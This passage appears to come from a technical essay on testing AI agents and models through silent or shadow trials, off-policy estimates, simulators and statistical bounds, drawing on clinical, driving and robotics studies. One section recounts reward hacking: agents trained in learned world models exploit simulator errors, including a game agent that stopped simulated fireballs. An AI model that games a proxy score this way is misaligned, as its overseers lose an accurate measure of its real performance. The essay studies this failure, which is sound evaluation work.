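Here $\mu$ is the acting system, which chooses the real action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$. The silent system $g$ makes its recommendation $b_t$ from $x_t$, the information it has about the situation. The test is harmless if no change to $b_t$ would change the probabilities of $a_t$. The two may still often be similar, because both depend on the same task.

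An agent that uses tools can easily break this condition. Opening an email can mark it as read, and a search can use up a quota that the live system needs. Engineers therefore have to work out which tools change something and block them. They also have to log the agent's proposal before the person acts, because an agent that can see the person's decision in the file may copy it.

Blocking tools is also a problem because an agent, unlike software that reads a scan and gives one answer, often needs the result of one step to choose the next. If it proposes an email to a supplier and nobody sends it, no reply arrives. The test can end there, or the program can show the agent what the person did instead and ask for another proposal. Asking again produces more data but has the same weakness as replaying a negotiation one message at a time.

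### Faults that show up on live data

Doctors at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children see infants with a swollen kidney. In some the swelling goes away by itself, while others need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants will need an operation. The original data covered 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients. On a random fifth of them, the model's AUROC was 0.90. (This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random kidney that needed surgery than to a random one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

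From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual without seeing the model's predictions. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded whether the clinicians had decided to operate. The model's AUROC on the 523 kidneys in this trial was 0.50, and it flagged all of them, including the 387 that didn't need surgery.

The main cause of the model's poor performance was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and putting both through the same processing steps didn't remove the difference. When the researchers saved the processed images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They had first suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys affected had also shifted. But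 giving the model the age and side had raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The researchers had found this fix by trying different changes on the same 523 kidneys, so they needed to test it on new data. They retrained the model on all the data so far and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, but the model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, think that comparing the two patient groups beforehand could have saved time. It would have revealed the difference in age, but that difference turned out to matter little. Testing on the old records would not have exposed the format problem, because those records were JPEGs too.

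Other faults develop slowly, as when a model's inputs change after training, which is called drift. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test at the University Hospital of Zurich of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, the AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on older data. One of the model's most useful clues had been a missing reason for the appointment. Staff left the reason out for about 13 to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5 or 6% by 2023.

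Language-model agents can lose accuracy in the same way. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that read doctors' notes about cancer patients and look for six side effects of immunotherapy. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now well outdated model. On 263 old notes, its F1 score for current side effects was 0.92. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system flags, and a perfect score is 1. When the system ran silently for three months on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The live scores also covered judgements about cause and certainty, but the system had done just as well on those with the old notes, so the fall is probably real. The researchers attribute it to new note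 templates, a wider mix of patients and changes in how doctors write.

Silent runs can also measure delay, technical reliability and whether the software can read the hospital's data, as *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) notes. They can measure cost too. Gallifant and colleagues' system cost about two cents a note, or $18.50 for the whole silent trial.

One advantage of shadow mode is that the model's warnings don't affect the outcomes. Once staff act on a model's warnings, they may prevent the events it predicted, and correct warnings then look like false alarms. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse.

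Hospitals don't run silent trials to a common standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials from around the world, which Tikhomirov and colleagues published in *Nature Health* the same year. The trials differed enormously in how researchers ran them and what they measured. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The reviewers found no formal guidelines, and a project called CANAIRI is now writing some. According to El Arab and colleagues, the review also found that researchers use inconsistent terms. So the claim that a product "passed a silent trial" means little unless readers know what the researchers compared its output with.

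### What a silent run cannot measure

After their silent test, McMahon and colleagues had a staff member phone patients whom the model rated as likely to miss their scan, for nine months in 2023. Of the 274 patients in this group, 21.9% missed the appointment, compared with 22.0% of 460 high-risk patients who received no call. With groups of this size, the study can't rule out a true difference of about six percentage points. The silent test had shown that the model could find people at higher risk, but it couldn't show whether phoning them would help, because no one was phoned during it.

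The caller reached only 58% of the patients. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%). People who answer the phone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway, so this difference doesn't show that the calls worked.

Staff can also react to a system's suggestions. Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent trial with a randomised experiment in which 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the system's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. Staff also agreed with each other far more often, but it isn't clear how much of this was an improvement. They may have agreed because the system drew their attention to the right sentence, or because they all accepted the same suggestion without checking it. A silent trial can't show whether suggestions mislead staff, because staff don't see them.

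### Agreement with a person is a weak score

In shadow mode the agent's own actions have no consequences to measure, so the obvious score is how often it agrees with the person, which treats the person's decision as the right answer. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choice of antibiotics with the clinicians' choices for 493 hospital admissions. The model's choices fitted a set of prescribing rules better than the clinicians' did, but a score based on agreement would have counted those improvements as errors. Fitting the rules better doesn't prove the model's choices were better for patients, because the study had no data on how patients would have fared under them.

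The kidney trial has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. "Needed surgery" meant the clinicians had chosen to operate. If they operated on some infants who would have recovered anyway, a model with a perfect score would recommend those operations too.

A shadow-mode trial can end before the true outcomes are known. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran commercial software in shadow mode for two months at seven English hospital trusts to learn which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The trial measured workload directly. Depending on the list of findings, the software would have prioritised between 11% and 38% of the 13,802 X-rays. But two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% did and measured the detection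 rate on a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer. Their preferred list caught 96% of that group. The original reports had already mentioned an abnormality on every X-ray in the group, so the figure doesn't show whether the software would find cancers that radiologists miss.

The same trial shows that a score can easily look impressive when most cases are alike. The researchers estimated that 99.95% of the X-rays the software left in the ordinary queue were free of lung cancer. If 1% of patients have cancer, software that prioritised X-rays at random would score 99% on this measure.

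Reading the disagreements between the agent and the person is more useful than counting them. A reviewer who sees both decisions without knowing who made which can judge them on their merits. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the agent and the person agreed, because otherwise they will miss the mistakes that both made.

### Why a good plan can lead to a failed turn

Agreement is an even weaker measure when each decision affects the next. Suppose a driving program runs in shadow mode while a person drives, and at one moment it would have steered slightly too far to the left. The next camera image still shows the car where the person put it, so the error doesn't carry over. If the program were driving, it would have to plan its next move from a position the person never reached.

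Scoring a program on recorded drives is therefore an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the program drives the car itself in a simulator. The two kinds of test can disagree, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two early findings. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a plan's distance from the recorded path and the quality of closed-loop driving. In a 2023 competition, the planner with the best score on recorded data drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the trading study) then matched the best scores on a popular collection of recorded drives with a small network that had no information about the road, only the car's own speed and acceleration.

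Developers have since improved the way they score planners on logs. A benchmark called NAVSIM checks whether a four-second plan would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress. Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores. The older distance measure had shown no significant correlation across seven planners. Eight planners is a small sample, and the two scores still ranked some of them differently. One very cautious planner came third on the logs but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score.

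A score can rank planners well and still give a false idea of how well any of them drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 269 ordinary turns in three simulators built from real drives. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86% to 95% of their plans for turns succeeded on the logs under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models completed 36% of turns on average. The recorded human drives passed on 88% to 100% of the turns, depending on the simulator.

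To find the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction on turns that a model normally completed. When the rotation was towards the model's weak side, between a fifth and a third of these turns failed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference. They also corrected each plan in failed turns by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. About half of these turns then succeeded, but almost none did with a correction of the same size in a random direction. A reviewer of shadow logs would probably dismiss disagreements that small.

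Part of the problem is that the models had learned from human drives, which contain few examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes the models make. The researchers started with a simple lane-keeping model that completed 19% of turns in one simulator. Further training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and training on situations the model got itself into while driving in the simulator raised it to 76%.

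These closed-loop results still come from simulators. Models did much better in the simulator their developers had used, which suggests that some failures elsewhere reflect unfamiliar simulators rather than bad driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that closed-loop scores depend on details such as the controller that turns a plan into steering. It also attributes the disagreement partly to log scores, which often penalise good alternatives. For example, a driver can pass a parked van early or late, but only one of these will match the recording.

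### Estimating untried decisions from the log

Shadow mode doesn't show how the agent's choices would have turned out, but we can estimate this in part from cases where the logged decision-maker made the same choice. Suppose a support desk answers complaints about broken goods with either a refund or a replacement. Over 1,000 complaints, it chose refunds at random 20% of the time, and 150 of the 200 customers who got refunds stayed with the company. An agent in shadow mode would have offered a refund every time. Since one in five complaints led to a refund, each refund counts for five complaints, and the estimated share of customers who would have stayed under the agent is $5 \times 150 / 1{,}000$, or 75%.

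This method is importance sampling, the basic form of off-policy evaluation. For $n$ logged episodes of $H$ steps each, the estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the result of episode $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is the action that the logged decision-maker took in situation $s_{i,t}$. The fraction divides the agent's probability of taking that action, $\pi$, by the logged decision-maker's probability, $\mu$, so episodes that the agent would have been more likely than the logged decision-maker to produce get more weight.

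The estimate is correct on average only under demanding conditions. The log must contain the probabilities $\mu$, or enough information to estimate them. The decision-maker must sometimes have taken each action the agent would take, because weighting cannot reveal the effect of an action nobody took. The log must also include whatever influenced both the choice and the result. For example, the estimate will be wrong if the desk offered refunds mainly to customers who sounded furious on the phone and nobody recorded their anger. Joshi and colleagues say that few people in medical AI know or accept these methods, and that users need to check how much the answer depends on assumptions that may not hold.

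Long tasks cause a different problem, which remains even if all the conditions hold. Suppose the logged decision-maker chooses between two options at random at each of ten steps, and the agent would always make one particular choice. The chance that an episode matches the agent's choices throughout is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

A log of 10,000 episodes will contain about ten such matches. Each gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero. One more success among the ten raises the estimated success rate by about 10 percentage points. If twelve episodes happen to match and all succeed, the estimate is an impossible 123%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ keeps the estimate within 100% but introduces a slight bias, and the estimate still depends on only about ten episodes.

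Even when the decision-maker usually agrees with the agent, few long episodes match throughout. If the decision-maker takes the agent's choice 90% of the time, about 35% of ten-step episodes match throughout, but only about 1 in 38,000 hundred-step episodes do. A hundred steps is not unusually long for an agent working on a computer. A learned world model can fill in the missing results, but then the estimate is only as good as that model.

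### A silent controller for language-model agents

The Tencent report shows how these limits affect a real log. The silent system was a controller for language-model agents, meant to save tokens without making the answers worse. At each turn it recommended how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the next prompt should be and how freely the agent could use tools.

In the shadow test, the controller's recommendations stayed within the limits Wang had set, and the logging ran without any intended effect on the agents' work. The software fell back on a default more often in some environments than in others, for reasons Wang had not fully traced. Wang concludes that the logs cannot be used to estimate actual savings, because they recorded the recommended settings and the rough type of task but not how many tokens the agents used.

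Adding token counts would have shown the cost of the settings in use, but not of the recommended ones. Wang notes that the logs also lacked enough outcome data and the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs. The settings were three numbers between 0 and 1, so the live system would rarely have used the exact combination recommended. Engineers would have had to group similar settings and assume that the differences within a group didn't matter.

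The evidence of savings came from running the controller live. In an experiment with 300 turns divided among five strategies, it used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline. Answer quality, as judged by another language model, did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that quality was equal.

Replaying old interactions also showed that the controller gave too small a tool allowance in 64% of the programming cases that needed tools. This was clear from its recommendations, without anyone carrying them out. A repair reduced the rate to 1%, and the estimated savings fell from 47% to 35%. These savings come from a model of token use, so they are less reliable than the experiment's results.

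Gallifant and colleagues learned much more from their silent trial because they chose a different kind of task. A shorter prompt saves something only if somebody uses it, but whether a doctor's note describes a side effect doesn't depend on what the agents say. Human reviewers could therefore read the same 884 notes and score the agents' answers.

### Tasks that suit shadow mode

A general-purpose agent is easiest to test in shadow mode on short decisions whose outcomes become known anyway. It can predict which deliveries will be late, and the company later sees which ones were. It can sort incoming support requests by department, and within a day or two the company knows which department resolved each one. A few weeks of shadow mode on such tasks can provide hundreds of scored decisions on current data, at little cost and no risk to customers.

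Some outcomes may never become known, as with a bank's rejected loan applicants. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heart disease from a cheap electrical recording. Confirming the diagnosis requires an ultrasound scan of the heart, which doctors order for only some patients. A silent test can score the model on those patients, but the model would be most useful for the others. In a live test, unlike a replay, developers can still have a random sample of the remaining cases checked.

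A single reply to a customer is harder to test. The draft isn't sent in shadow mode, so people have to judge it. Before any customer reads the agent's replies, reviewers can catch false statements and promises that the company can't keep, but they are less able to tell whether a reply would have satisfied the customer.

Shadow mode, like replay, is a poor test of long tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as reorganising a company's files or managing a project for a month. Developers can still test individual decisions within these tasks, such as whether the agent would have asked for approval before signing. But they need a simulated environment or a limited live release to see how the agent handles the results of its own actions.

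## How simulator errors grow, and how many trials count as evidence

An agent in a simulated environment can carry out a long task from start to finish and see what each action leads to. But each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early simulator error can make every later step wrong.

### Fifty steps with a 1% error

Suppose an agent fills in forms on a simulated copy of a supplier's website. At some step it presses "save". The copy stores the form, but the real site would have shown a warning, so from then on the simulated run and the real one are in different states. If the chance of such a split is at most 1% at every step, the two runs are still together after 50 steps with a probability of at least $0.99^{50}$. The chance that they have split is therefore at most

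$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

After 100 steps the limit is 63%. To keep it below 5% for 50 steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.1% or less. These are upper limits because the runs can match again after diverging, for instance if the agent dismisses the warning and saves again.

Some splits also matter more than others. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far a simulator's predicted score can be from the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a bound equivalent to

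$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)\big| \le L\,\epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma L^2 \epsilon_T.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy in the real system, starting from state $s$, and $\hat{V}^{\pi}(s)$ is the same total in the simulator. The reward for each step is between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so each step counts a little less than the one before and the total covers roughly $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon. $\epsilon_R$ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the reward for a step. $\epsilon_T$ is its largest total error in predicting the probabilities of the next state, summed over all possible next states. A 1% chance of a split gives an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02, because the simulator puts 1% too little probability on one state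 and 1% too much on another, and the sum includes both errors.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer run has more steps where an error can occur and more later steps for each error to affect. With perfect reward predictions and an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02, the bound for an effective horizon of 50 steps is 24.5, when the highest possible total reward is 50. For 100 steps it is 99 out of 100, which is too loose to be of almost any use. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

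### Why real errors are often smaller

The lemma assumes that the simulator's worst error in any state could occur at every step. A plant simulator that is inaccurate only near an emergency shutdown gets the same $\epsilon_T$ as one that is equally inaccurate everywhere, even if the agent never brings the plant close to a shutdown.

The original formula also overcounts. Lobel and Parr point out that it lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at each step without any check that the total stays below 100%. Their corrected bound is

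$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which gives 16.4 instead of 24.5 in the 50-step example. Nobody can tighten it further without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Their system has a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns 0. In one version the system stays in the good state forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of slipping into the bad state, and it never gets out. A rover that sinks into sand is in much the same position, while a rover that misses a waypoint can usually drive back.

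Feedback can keep recoverable errors small. Let $e_t$ be the distance between a rover's real position and its simulated one, and suppose that

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d,$$

where $d$ is the new error at each step and $a$ is the share of the old error that remains. If $d$ is 1 cm and nothing corrects the rover, $a$ is 1 and the error after 50 steps is 50 cm. If the rover measures its position and removes half of the error each time, the error never exceeds 2 cm. In an unstable system, where errors grow by 10% per step, it passes 11 metres. The simulator is equally accurate per step in all three cases, so a figure for its one-step accuracy says little until we know what the system does with errors.

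Frequent replanning, as in model predictive control, helps for a similar reason. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a controller that swings a simulated two-link pendulum upright, and found only small differences. The paper suggests this was probably because the controller planned only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step, but it reports this comparison for just one task.

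Replanning can't undo an irreversible action such as an engine burn. It also does little to help a validator that accepts an action based on its predicted effects over the next 30 minutes, because that decision depends on the whole forecast.

### How search finds a simulator's mistakes

The errors described so far were accidental. Simulator errors are a harder problem when an agent searches for the highest simulated score, because a high score may come from a mistake in the simulator.

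Suppose a simulator predicts the yields of 1,000 production plans. It is accurate to within 1% for 990 of them but predicts twice the true yield for the other ten. Its average error is under 2%, but if the plans' true yields are similar, an agent that chooses the highest predicted yield will pick one of those ten. The best of a hundred backtests also looks better than it is, because it was partly lucky. A test on new data will usually show this, whereas rerunning the simulator will repeat the same error.

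Training selects behaviour in the same way. Researchers call the result model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) describes as a policy getting high rewards in a learned model but not in the real environment.

In work published in 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive, then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some runs. It could also make fireballs disappear as they began to form, and neither trick worked in the real game.

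Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the monsters in the model failed to shoot, no matter what the agent did. The agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player making random moves. At the best setting, it averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. More randomness made the task too hard to learn well, and the average in the real game fell to 753 steps.

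*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost always possible. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If developers can adjust a policy continuously, such a pair exists for any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as they rank in reality, except in trivial cases where every policy scores the same. The result is weaker than the title suggests, because the two policies may differ by a negligible amount and training may never reach them.

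The same paper has a more useful result about how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let $\delta$ be the largest chance of a split at any step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal that the developers will tolerate. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, provided that the effective horizon is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

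With a 1% chance of a split and a tolerance equal to the highest reward for one step, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require a simulator a hundred times as accurate. Like the simulation lemma, the formula describes the worst case, so longer plans may still stay within the tolerance, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Remedies and what they leave out

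In domain randomisation, developers choose a range $p$ for settings $\xi$ such as mass, friction and sensor delay, and look for the policy with the best average score $J$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

Tricks that work at only one exact setting then score badly. A wide range is more likely to include the real values, but a robot that has to cope with both ice and rubber may move too cautiously on either. A good average can also hide a few combinations of settings in which the policy always fails. Developers can train for the worst combination instead, but this makes the policy even more cautious.

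Randomising a simulator's settings can't repair errors in how it models contact, which is a problem for robot hands. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveys 113 methods for teaching hands to handle objects, almost half of which rely on reinforcement learning in a simulator. The equations of motion change form each time a finger makes or breaks contact with an object. Simulators solve these equations only approximately, and may let a finger sink slightly into a solid object. Randomising the friction changes one number in the approximation and leaves the rest as it was. Abuelsamen also found that when papers do report how far a hand sinks into an object, they don't measure it in the physics that produced the motion. A reader therefore can't tell whether a successful simulated grip depends on an overlap that no real hand could produce.

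Another remedy is to train several world models, each from a different random starting point or a different sample of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, so when the predictions differ, developers can end the simulated run or give its result less weight. But models trained on the same incomplete data can all make the same wrong prediction, much as both of Ariane 5's inertial units failed on the same value.

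Developers can also make unfamiliar situations unattractive by reducing the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The term $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in state $s$, often by the disagreement among several models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A stricter method, MOReL, ends the simulated run whenever the model is too uncertain. This keeps the agent close to what the data cover, but also rules out good actions that nobody has tried. In an emergency, nearly every option may be unfamiliar. A state can also look familiar when it isn't, because it differs in something that no sensor measures.

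None of these remedies adds a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Suppose a rover simulator has no crusts that break under a wheel. Developers could randomise the strength of the soil, train five models on drives over firm ground and penalise unusual slopes, and the rover might still drive across a flat, ordinary-looking crust. Someone has to learn from the real world that crusts exist and then add them to the simulator. (The digital twin in the distillation experiments had no such gaps because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant.)

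### What a clean record proves

Real trials can reveal a missing mechanism, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

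If an agent completes $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean trials, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to an agent's record. If nobody reconciles the accounts until the end of the quarter, a week of payments without a reported error is weak evidence that the payments were right.

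The bound on the failure rate also applies separately to each kind of case, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, its overall bound is 0.1%. But if only 30 of those tasks involved deleting files, the bound for deletions is about 10%.

Tests of agents can easily break the assumption of independence. A developer may run 1,000 tests by rewording ten basic tasks a hundred times each. If the wording hardly affects the outcome, the tests provide little more information than ten trials, for which the bound is about 26%. Passing every test is also evidence only about conditions like those tested.

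The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, which estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

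That was the easiest case, since it assumed a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate, and the fleet could drive that far in two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

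A decade later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the first distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Most of these miles came from carrying passengers, so the company didn't have them as evidence when it decided to start the service. The cars also used many software versions over those miles, which makes the record weaker evidence about the latest version.

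Simulation can help with rare events because developers can start a run just before the danger and skip the millions of uneventful miles. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but it doesn't show how often the software would get into new kinds of dangerous situations.

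### Correcting ten thousand runs with a hundred pairs

More simulated runs make an estimate more precise without necessarily making it more accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated runs. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

With a million runs, the margin would shrink to 0.04 percentage points. But if the agent would succeed only 93% of the time in reality, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong. The margin measures random variation among simulated runs and leaves out the simulator's bias.

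A small number of real trials can correct that bias if engineers simulate the same cases. They take a random sample of cases, run the agent on each one both in reality and in the simulator, and compare the results. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i).$$

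Here $F$ is 1 if the simulated run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $Y$ is defined the same way for the real trial. The first term is the simulated success rate. The second adjusts that rate by the average difference between the paired real and simulated results.

Suppose engineers run 100 pairs and find three disagreements, in all of which the agent succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. The correction is −3 points, so the estimate is 93%. Its standard error is

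$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 - 0.03^2}{100} + \frac{0.0384}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.017,$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points. Now suppose instead that there are nine disagreements: seven real failures that the simulator missed, and two real successes where the simulated run failed. The estimate falls to 91%, and the margin grows to 5.8 points. The table compares the two cases, assuming that 96 of the 100 simulated runs in the pairs succeeded.

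| | Three disagreements | Nine disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success, real failure | 3 | 7 |
| Simulated failure, real success | 0 | 2 |
| Corrected estimate | 93% | 91% |
| Margin with the simulator | ±3.4 points | ±5.8 points |
| Margin from the 100 real trials alone | ±5.0 points | ±5.6 points |
| Correlation between simulated and real results | 0.74 | 0.29 |

In the first case, 100 real trials with the simulator are about as informative as 220 without it. In the second, the engineers would have done slightly better without the simulator. The simulator helps only if $Y-F$ varies less than $Y$ does, so it has to predict both which cases will fail and roughly how many. A large but constant bias would be fine, because the engineers could estimate it from the pairs and subtract it.

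The formula can mislead when disagreements are rare. If all 100 pairs agreed, it would give a correction of zero and a margin of only 0.4 points. But by the $3/n$ rule, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of cases. A hundred pairs therefore can't confirm a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many simulated runs produced it.

### A test with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so researchers have good reason to want more information from each trial. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of the 113 papers stated how many trials they ran.

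Badithela and colleagues tried the paired method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. To make the pairs match more closely, they used the same random seeds for the real and simulated trials and averaged the simulated results over 20 slightly different starting positions.

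The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 over 60 pairs. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 points to 16, and the method needed more than 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed just over 20% fewer real trials. These reductions are smaller than in the first worked case, probably in part because the researchers used stricter intervals that remain valid for small samples.

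They then dropped the starting position where the second policy did worst, leaving three. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulator no longer saved any trials. Much of the simulator's earlier value had probably come from predicting that this position was hard. It couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble at the three easier ones. Only the set of cases had changed, so a correlation measured on one set may not hold for another.

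For the second policy, the main version of the method also gained little from simulation beyond about 500 additional runs. Even when the researchers resampled their simulated objects to imitate as many as 50,000 runs, the differences within the 60 pairs limited how narrow the interval could become.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for more delicate tasks, also uses paired real trials to adjust its simulated scores. Those trials can correct errors in the simulator's predictions, but they can't fix a poor definition of success. Standard tests often report that robots grasp objects more than 95% of the time. When the researchers required a grasp on the correct part of the object, the best policy succeeded 80% of the time. When they changed the instruction from the part a policy had learned to grasp to another part of the same object, none of the five policies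 they tested ever succeeded.

The correction also depends on choosing the real trials at random from the cases the estimate is meant to cover. This is difficult when trials are dangerous, because engineers will naturally choose the safest ones. A hundred pairs from a plant in normal operation provide very little evidence about the simulator's accuracy during a loss of cooling.

Past incidents can fill part of this gap. Engineers can start the simulator from the recorded state of the plant, enter what the operators did and compare the result with what happened. Each incident then provides a pair of simulated and real outcomes without a new trial. As with any replay, these pairs cover only actions that operators chose.

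## Replica software and learned world models for general-purpose agents

No physical equation predicts what a web page will show after a click, or whether a database will accept a change. But developers can often run another copy of the software, which is an advantage it has over a chemical plant.

Developers use four substitutes for the real workplace. They build copies of applications, such as a support desk, and write a program that checks the result of the agent's work. They run real server software on spare machines and break it on purpose to see whether the agent can repair it. They have a language model simulate the environment by reading each action and writing the page or message that might follow. They also have the agent predict the result of each action it is considering. Copied applications and broken servers carry out the agent's actions in running code, while a language model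 only predicts the response.

### How a verifier marks work in a copied application

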